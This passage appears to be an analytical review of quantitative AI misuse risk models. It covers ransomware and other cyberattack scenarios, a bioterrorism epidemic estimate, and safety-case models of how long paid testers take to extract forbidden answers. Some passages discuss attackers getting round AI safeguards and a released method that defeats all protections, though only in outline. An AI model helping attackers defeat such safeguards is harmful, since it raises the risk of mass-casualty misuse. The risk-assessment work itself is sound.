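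In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the general method, which borrows from nuclear risk assessment. They started with cyberattacks because AI is already raising the risk there and the harm is easy to express in dollars. They also warn that they have little data on harm that can be traced to AI, which makes any such model hard to check.

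The nine scenarios cover attackers from amateurs to the best state hacking units:

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur | Diverting a company's payments through fake emails |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion; stealing passwords to sell |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
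| Leading state-linked units | Cutting off power at a regional utility; cutting off power at a multi-state utility |
| Top unit of a leading state | Stealing designs from a weapons maker |

For each scenario, the team first estimated every term as if attackers had no useful AI. They took these baseline values from police, government and industry reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. One specialist reviewed each model.

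They then asked how the values would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The team also did this for the ransomware scenario, for comparison. A simulation combined the answers at two levels of ability, that of the best AI in October 2025 and that of a system able to solve the hardest problems in both benchmarks.

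### Ten gangs, 200 attempts each

The small-firm ransomware scenario shows where the numbers come from. Murray and colleagues begin with about 700 *affiliates*, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operation. They take about 200 of these to be groups of roughly ten professionals. They then assume that 40 percent of those groups attack firms of the right size, that 40 percent of the remainder both steal and lock data, and that 29 percent of what is left break in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet:

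200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 = 9.3

They round this to 10 gangs, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 40. The starting figure of 700 is also uncertain because it covers only eight ransomware operations, and their sources suggest about 80 were active. If each of the other 72 had only ten affiliates, the total would double, although some affiliates may work for several operations.

Failed attempts leave few records, so the team estimated the number of attempts per gang in three indirect ways. From working hours, it estimated three attempts a week, or about 150 a year. From past successes, it estimated 350 a year, assuming that each of the ten members succeeds three or four times a year and one attempt in ten works. The third estimate assumes that a gang needs one ransom a month to stay motivated. If one attempt in ten works and three victims in ten pay, that takes 12 / (0.1 × 0.3) = 400 attempts a year.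 The team chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The second of these estimates depends on whether an affiliate is one person or a whole group. The LockBit operation had about 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, which is 3.3 victims per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues treat this as a rate per person and multiply by ten to get the rate for a gang. But when they count gangs, they define an affiliate as the whole group. If LockBit's affiliates were groups, the estimate would be about 35 attempts a year instead of 350. Court records show that two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least four to six attacks a year, which supports the higher figure, though prosecutors may be more likely to catch the busiest criminals.

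The model calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of nine steps, each between 50 and 90 percent, which gives 6.4 percent. Two of the estimates of attempts used 10 percent instead. With 6.4 percent, they would rise to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the team's range.

The damage per success is $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, counting victims who pay nothing. The whole calculation, with the damage rounded to $0.8 million, is then

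10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Some of these inputs can be checked. The model assumes that 30 percent of victims pay, which is close to Verizon's figure of 31 percent. The model's damage figure is harder to reconcile with the FBI's data. At $815,000 each, the 3,611 complaints would add up to $2.9 billion, about 90 times the reported losses. Recovery costs, which the FBI mostly leaves out, explain much of the gap, but even the average ransom in the model is 18 times the average reported loss. Cybercrime data are therefore much better for counting attacks than for measuring their cost.

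The AI model's answers change the two parts of the frequency by different amounts. The table gives the most likely values, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

| | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12.0 (4–58) | 17.7 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | About 2,600 | About 4,400 |

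With the stronger AI, the number of gangs rises by 77 percent and the attempts per gang by 25 percent, so new gangs account for most of the growth in attempts. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the baseline.

The split between the number of gangs and the attempts per gang is also less certain than the total, because the 29 percent used to count gangs is a share of attacks. If all 32 gangs at the previous step instead used this method to break in for 29 percent of their attempts, each would make 58 such attempts, and the total would be almost the same. But the baseline for judging whether AI is creating new gangs would then be 32 instead of 10.

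### What the nine models found

Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and it rose most in the scenario of an amateur sending fake emails. No single term dominated the changes, but the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts said this was because more attempts would increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure.

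The team included only scenarios in which it expected AI to help noticeably, so increases in seven of the nine are not strong evidence that AI makes cyberattacks worse. The two declines, in espionage and in ransomware against large firms, are also doubtful. The reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. Murray and colleagues point to a second cause, which is that the AI model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

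A narrower range can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team calculates the average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline is 10 gangs with limits of 1 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert then answers 12 with limits of 8 and 16, the average falls by a ninth, to 12, even though the best guess has risen by a fifth. The same effect could have hidden part of the increase in the other scenarios.

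In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm from AI were in places more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups agreed fairly well on the chance of success at each step, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 percent lower for quantities such as the number of actors. The human answers were not always reliable either. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

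Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest comparing scenarios instead. Even comparisons need care, because the width of a range can turn an increase into a decrease.

### Attackers and defenders who respond

The model treats its terms as independent, but a change in one can affect the others through profit. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success in the ransomware scenario. With everything else fixed, the harm doubles from $102 million to about $205 million a year. If the higher profits also attract five more gangs, it reaches $307 million. Firms might then improve their defences, and if that cuts the chance of success by a third, the harm falls back to $205 million. This matches the model's estimate only because the effects of more gangs and better defences happen to cancel.

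The team left out better defences because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That may be true for a year or two, and small firms are often slow to update their systems, but the assumption is weaker for a model meant to cover future AI systems. The team also assumes that attackers can get round any safeguards on the AI, so the models' results are too high wherever safeguards work.

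One critic argued that the team should ask experts for the total damage instead, since the experts would allow for these responses in their answers. The critic added that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how the parts fit together. The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that people who answer a broad one may be imagining different attacks, and that estimating each term separately shows where the risk comes from. They accepted that their models leave out the link between profit and the number of attacks. They said statistical tools could represent this link, but experts would then have to estimate even more numbers, perhaps badly. They hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad one to check the detailed one.

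For ransomware, the trackers' counts are a better check than either, and nobody can run this kind of check on an estimate of epidemic terrorism. In the model, a gang of ten has 12.8 successes a year (200 × 0.064), or 1.28 per member. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people in the trade would have about 3,800 successes a year, at most about half the number the trackers record. So the model's success rate, its number of attempts or the estimated size of the trade is probably too low.

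### From ransomware to catastrophe

Ransomware gangs need victims who can still pay. People who want to cripple a country have different aims, so the number of gangs is a poor guide to the number of such people. Attackers had financial motives in 99 percent of the healthcare breaches that Verizon analysed, 98 percent of those in finance and 87 percent of those in manufacturing, where 15 percent involved espionage. Sabotage is not among the main motives listed, partly because Verizon classes an attack that wrecks a system without exposing any data as an incident but not a breach.

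Nobody has measured what share of cyberattacks aims at catastrophe, and Anthropic's figures on 832 banned hacking accounts don't provide it. So even with an accurate count of attacks, an estimate of catastrophic attempts depends on an assumed share. With 10,000 ransomware attacks a year, a share of one in 10,000 would mean one catastrophic attempt a year, and a share of one in a million would mean one a century.

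States are the most likely to have the skill for a catastrophic attack, and profit does not drive their timing. In both power-grid scenarios, the attackers prepare an outage for a future crisis and limit the damage to avoid full retaliation, so even these scenarios stop short of mass death. Suppose a crisis breaks out in one year out of 50, and a state then makes 20 attempts, for an average of 0.4 attempts a year. The probability of ten years without an attempt is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent. Under the Poisson model, it would be only 2 percent, so an analyst who saw ten quiet years would wrongly conclude that 0.4 was too high.

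The method also doesn't work for attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The researchers would set both the number of actors and the number of attempts without AI at zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. Someone would have to choose new values directly, and ransomware statistics provide no basis for choosing them.

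Counts of cybercrime attempts are more useful for estimating catastrophes that nobody intends. According to the FBI, the ten most reported types of ransomware mainly affected manufacturing, healthcare and government facilities, and an attack on any of these could do far more harm than the gang expected. Trackers already count these attempts, so the missing number is how often the damage becomes catastrophic. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts may overlook such rare extremes when they estimate average damage. If one successful attack in 100,000 cost $50 billion, it would add $500,000 to the average damage per success, compared with the $815,000 in the ransomware model. At 10,000 successful attacks a year, such a disaster would happen about once a decade, and there would be a 37 percent chance that ten years of records included none.

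## What the frequency does in an AI risk estimate, and whether AI changes it

Modellers of epidemic terrorism have no record of attacks to check against, so they have to choose a frequency of attempts and use it to calculate their estimate. Righetti published his whole calculation, so readers can see how much the result depends on that choice.

### From a group of people to an epidemic

The model has six terms. The first is the number of people who have the right education and could afford a basic laboratory, estimated to cost $10,000 to $100,000. The second is the share of those people who could make a virus under good laboratory conditions, and the third is the share of that group who would also succeed outside those conditions, without the police or a supplier stopping them. Together, these three give the number of capable actors. The fourth is the radicalization rate, estimated from past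 plots, other kinds of violence and extreme beliefs. The last two are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, defined as more than 10,000 deaths, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would also succeed outside the laboratory | Capable actors | Rate per million person-years | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.0066 |
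| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The last column adds up to 0.0101, or about a 1 percent chance of an attack each year. Righetti gives a release a 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic. He gets there from a 40 percent chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks it and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16 percent, which he rounds up. The result is

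0.0101 × 0.2 = 0.002

or one epidemic every 500 years. This assumes that, within each group, the people who could succeed are exactly as likely to try as the people who couldn't.

Multiplying across the table doesn't quite reproduce Righetti's counts. In the second row, 20 million × 1% × 26% is 52,000, about half the 100,000 he gives. This is probably because his counts are averages over wide, lopsided ranges. He puts the graduates' success outside the laboratory at 10 to 70 percent, and 26 percent is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the range's average.

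The same lopsidedness explains why his simulation gives 0.15 percent a year instead of 0.2. The 0.15 percent is a median, while the counts in the table are averages, which a few very high values pull up. Those averages add up to 171,000 capable actors, compared with a median total of 89,000 in the simulation.

For most decisions the average is a better figure than the median, as it was in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. Righetti's 90 percent interval for the yearly risk runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. A log-normal distribution with that interval and his median has an average of about 0.35 percent, more than twice the median. His "2,000 expected deaths" a year is also a median. With his interval of 146 to 35,000 deaths, the average would be about 8,000.

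### The same calculation with AI

In Righetti's main AI scenario, a system raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory trial by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack to a standard that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. He raises the laboratory success rate from 1 to 11 percent for these graduates, from 20 to 40 percent for biologists, and from 0.1 to 1 percent for everyone else. He leaves success outside the laboratory unchanged because he expects the lower ability of the people who now get that far to offset the AI's help with planning.

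He also doubles the radicalization rate for everyone except the biologists, reasoning that more people would try if they knew they were more likely to succeed. The table below shows the effect of this doubling separately. It uses the rounded values from his summary, which differ slightly from those above.

| Group | Capable actors, no AI | Capable actors, AI | Attacks per year, no AI | Attacks per year, AI, same rates | Attacks per year, AI, doubled rates |
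|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.0060 | 0.0121 | 0.0121 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 66,000 | 726,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0218 | 0.0436 |
| Everyone else | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0066 | 0.0132 |
| Total | 152,000 | 1.43 million | 0.0087 | 0.0404 | 0.0688 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | | | 0.17% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

His simulated medians are again lower, at 981,000 capable actors and 1.05 percent a year. Almost half of the increase from 0.17 to 1.4 percent comes from the doubling, which is a guess about motives. Laboratory trials could not confirm it because they measure what volunteers can do, not how many people want to kill.

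Biologists carry out 70 percent of the attacks without AI. With AI and the doubled rates, their share falls to 18 percent, and science graduates carry out 63 percent. The rate for graduates, 0.03 per million, therefore matters most in the AI scenario. It is also one of the hardest to defend, because it is higher than any rate Righetti derived from past plots or extreme beliefs.

One row of the summary must be mislabeled. The row gives 67 percent of biologists and 33 percent of the others as the shares who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses these figures as the shares who succeed, and according to the main text, biologists would find it easier to avoid suspicion. Taking the label literally would barely change the estimated risk without AI, but would raise the risk with AI from 1.4 to 2.4 percent a year. The figure for the others is also inconsistent in the main text,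 which gives 26 percent in a table and 50 percent in the prose.

### How far the rates drive the total

For biologists, the 90 percent intervals in Righetti's model are:

| Term | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40,000 | 400,000 | 10 |
| Could make a virus | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 40% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Radicalization rate, per million person-years | 0.03 | 3 | 100 |
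| Release becomes an epidemic | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |

The death toll is the only other input as uncertain as the radicalization rate, and it doesn't affect how often epidemics happen. With the 171,000 capable actors in the first table, there would be 0.0011 attacks a year (one in 900 years) if every rate were at its lower limit, and 0.11 (one in nine years) if every rate were at its upper limit. The yearly chance of an epidemic therefore ranges from 0.02 to 2.2 percent, with no change in anyone's skill.

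That range is wider than Righetti's interval of 0.02 to 1.4 percent, even though his also allows for uncertainty in the other terms. His interval spans a factor of 70, less than the factor of 100 for each rate. This can happen only if high rates in some groups offset low rates in others in the simulation. But the three rates depend on many of the same judgements, such as how many plots go unrecorded. If he has misjudged those, he has probably misjudged all three rates in the same direction, and the true uncertainty is larger than he reports.

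Changing the rates of attempts can also change how much AI multiplies the risk. Suppose that, with or without AI, everybody except the biologists makes attempts at 0.0025 per million person-years, the corrected rate of plots to kill a US president. The chance of an epidemic is then 0.13 percent a year without AI and 0.31 percent with it. AI multiplies the risk by 2.4, compared with 8 at his own rates, because most of the people it makes capable belong to groups that hardly ever try under this assumption.

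In Righetti's estimate, ability and intent reinforce each other. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate alone to 10 percent leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their radicalization rate alone to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both to those levels takes the median above 100,000.

The model's eleven reviewers did not narrow this uncertainty much. The superforecasters' median range for graduates was 0.01 to 1 attempts per million, about three times as high as Righetti's, and in several cases two reviewers' ranges for the same term didn't overlap. The median subject-matter expert expected AI to raise the number of capable actors from 75,000 to 350,000 and to triple the risk of an epidemic, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year. That is a much smaller change than Righetti estimated.

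### A fixed number of attempts, or a growing one

Other models handle the number of attempts very differently. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a model argument that a company could use to show that its safeguards keep risk below a set limit. Paid testers try to get forbidden answers out of an AI system, and the company records how long this takes them. A real attacker would lose the same time, and some would give up before succeeding. The risk is

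risk per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average allows for how long different people are willing to keep trying. The company calculates this with and without its AI system, and the difference is the risk that the system adds.

Clymer and colleagues use the same number of attempts in both calculations. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that all of them can be made conservative. This one takes some care to make conservative. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, with a 1 percent chance of success without AI and a 2 percent chance with a safeguarded system. The system then adds

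10 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

successful attacks a year. If its availability also attracts five more people, it adds

15 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.2

Increasing the number of attempts by half, from 10 to 15, doubles the added risk from 0.1 to 0.2. The five extra attempts would not have happened without AI, so their whole chance of success counts as added risk. If the company entered 15 attempts in the calculations both with and without AI, it would get only 0.15. It would have to enter 20 in both to get the right answer.

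The company also needs an estimate of the number of attempts that defines an attempt the same way its risk model does. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt after more than two weeks of effort, while Righetti requires a month. If people give up between two and four weeks as fast as Righetti assumes they do later, the shorter definition gives about twice as many attempts. A company that used his estimate of the number of attempts in Clymer and colleagues' model would then accidentally halve its risk estimate.

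The assumption of a steady flow of attempts matters most when safeguards fail suddenly. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a method that defeats all of a system's protections. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so they concluded that a company could safely take one month to respond. They assumed that the release would not change how many people try or when. But news that an AI system will now answer anything could prompt many people to start at once. These newcomers would still need time to do the work, but the delay could be shorter than three months.

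Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take nearly the opposite approach for cyberattacks. They aim to give AI companies common limits for dangerous capabilities. They divide an estimated $500 billion of yearly cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack, and then assume that AI adds a fraction to the number of attempts of each kind. The fraction is 20 percent for stealing passwords with fake messages and 2 percent for attacks on a whole country. For the fake messages, the added harm is

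0.20 × 80 million attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The total across all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year for a public model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues chose the fractions themselves to illustrate the method.

The calculation counts only the attempts that AI adds. It assumes that the 80 million attempts that would have happened anyway still succeed 10 percent of the time, while the new ones, helped by AI, succeed 12 percent of the time. If existing criminals got the same help, the damage from fake messages would rise by another $16 billion. If AI attracted no new attempts, the formula would give zero added harm, however much more often attacks succeeded. The safety case, by contrast, doesn't allow for AI adding attempts.

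Anterola and colleagues also warn that the number of attempts may no longer depend on the number of attackers. If AI systems can carry out attacks on their own at machine speed, one person could launch as many as a gang does now. A rate per person would then be a poor guide to the number of attempts, and an analyst would need to know how many systems are running and who controls them.

For biological weapons, they use the same formula but give no value for the number of attempts. They call the rate of sophisticated modern attacks effectively zero, which would make the risk zero regardless of what AI can do. Instead, they consider only the chance that an attempt succeeds, and suggest a limit that would apply when AI raises this chance by some factor, such as two. This limit can be set without knowing the number of attempts, but doubling the chance of success adds much more risk if someone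 tries every year than if someone tries once a century.

A company can also judge likelihood without a rate. In 2024, Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry proposed a framework for judging whether an AI system could serve a given harmful purpose, how well it performs, and whether anyone has been seen using it that way. These judgments can show that a threat has moved from theory to practice, and they require much less data than estimating a frequency does. But a single confirmed case and a hundred cases a year would both qualify as observed use, so a risk calculation still needs a count.

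### Do easier tools produce more attempts?

Righetti's doubling is a guess about how strongly people respond to better odds of success. In his scenario, the share of graduates who can make a virus rises elevenfold. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the chance of an epidemic would be 0.8 percent a year. If attempts in each group rose in proportion to its laboratory success, the chance would be 6.6 percent. His estimate of 1.4 percent is much closer to the first figure than to the second.

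Some evidence suggests that difficulty puts attackers off. Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after its efforts to make biological agents failed, and in 12 of the 32 abandoned plots in the Maryland database, the plotters ended up planning a conventional attack. These people wanted to kill but gave up a particular weapon because it was too hard. Some of them might have kept working on it if it had been easier.

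Righetti's model includes a rule for this. He assumes that about half of the people still working on a weapon give up each time the required effort doubles:

| Months of effort | Share of those who reached one month |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 12 | 8% |
| 24 | 4% |

If AI cut a twelve-month project to three months, four times as many people would stay long enough to finish. The evidence for the rule behind this estimate is mixed. Experts and superforecasters gave similar figures in a survey, with a steeper drop after a year. Case studies of actual plots suggest more persistence, with 37 to 64 percent lasting six months, but they seldom include people who lose interest after five weeks. Righetti also looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions, though only as a rough check.

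The rule, however, is about whether people finish an attempt they have already begun. Righetti's laboratory success rates already allow for people who give up, so the effect of a faster route belongs in those rates. Raising the radicalization rate as well is justified only to account for people who would otherwise never have started. Raising it because more people would persist would count the same effect twice.

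There is much less evidence about people who never started, and most of it suggests that making attacks easier prompts few of them to try. Attackers usually choose simple weapons even when they could manage something harder. Laboratory methods for working with viruses have become simpler since the 1980s, yet the Maryland database contains no biological attack after 2011 that used anything but a toxin. This is only modest evidence about AI, because the work remained too hard for nearly everyone throughout that period. More people might try only once success looks realistic.

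The COVID-19 pandemic did not visibly increase jihadist groups' interest in biological weapons, but it also did not make viruses easier to build. This suggests that publicity alone does not attract such groups to these weapons. It is weak evidence of what they would do with a capable AI assistant, or of what individuals who answer to no group would do.

AI also helps with ordinary weapons, as the bombers who consulted chatbots show. If it makes bombs and viruses easier to build by the same proportion, bombs are still far easier. Some people who might have considered a virus could then settle for a more effective bomb. The number of violent plots could rise while the number of attempts to start an epidemic stayed the same or fell.

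The evidence supports expecting some increase in attempts by people who already want to kill on a large scale, but there is little evidence that AI would create many more such people. A doubling of attempts is a reasonable guess, though the evidence doesn't rule out a fivefold increase or one too small to notice.

**Waves and imitation.** Jihadist attacks in the West rose during the 2010s from under five a year to more than 15. If attacks arrived independently at a constant five a year, a year with 15 or more would occur about once in 4,400 years, so the rate must have changed. Righetti cites research suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings can lead to more of both.

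Imitation multiplies the number of attempts. If each attempt inspires 0.5 others on average, every spontaneous attempt leads to a total of two, counting itself (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each inspires 0.8 others, the total is five. So far, hardly anyone inspired by a skilled biologist's attack would have been able to repeat it. In Righetti's AI scenario, about one science graduate in nine could make a virus, compared with one in a hundred now, so a wave of imitators who would once have failed might cause several more releases.

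If AI did double the rates, it might take a long time to find out. Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year when applied to everyone in the three groups, and 5.2 in the AI scenario. Even with a complete record of attempts, it would take about three years on average for the evidence to favour the higher rate by 20 to 1. If only one attempt in ten came to light, it would take about 30 years, and the AI systems would have changed many times by then.

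### When the frequency cancels out

Some decisions can be made without knowing how often people attempt misuse. Suppose one safeguard cuts an attacker's chance of success from 5 percent to 2 percent, and another at the same price cuts it to 3 percent. The first prevents 1.5 times as many successful attacks, whether people make one attempt a year or one a century. Similarly, Anterola and colleagues estimate that adding safety filters to a public AI system would leave 58 percent of the harm the system adds. They would have reached the same percentage if they had halved all their figures for added attempts.

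This works only if both safeguards apply to the same attackers. Suppose a company in Righetti's AI scenario can withhold dangerous help either from biologists or from everyone else. At his rates, restricting everyone else lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic by 1.1 percentage points, and restricting biologists lowers it by 0.12. But if people who aren't biologists make attempts at the rate of presidential plots, restricting them lowers the chance by only 0.06 points, so restricting biologists becomes the better choice. The ranking depends on the groups' rates relative to each other, so multiplying every rate by ten would not change it.

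The frequency of attempts also matters if a safeguard discourages people from trying. A company that tests only how often its safeguards block attackers will miss this benefit.

The frequency of attempts matters most when someone has to decide whether the total risk is acceptable. Righetti estimates that his main AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion by the US government's valuation of a life. He concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if everyone in the AI scenario made attempts at the one-in-a-billion yearly rate from his appendix, there would be one epidemic every 3,500 years, and AI would add about 640 expected deaths a year, which is below that threshold. His main rates, with the same rounded values for everything else, give 30,000,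 which is well above it.

A limit on the size of a single event avoids this problem. California's law on advanced AI, for instance, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every epidemic in Righetti's model would exceed that limit, so a regulator who relied on size alone would treat an epidemic expected every 70 years the same as one expected every 3,500 years.
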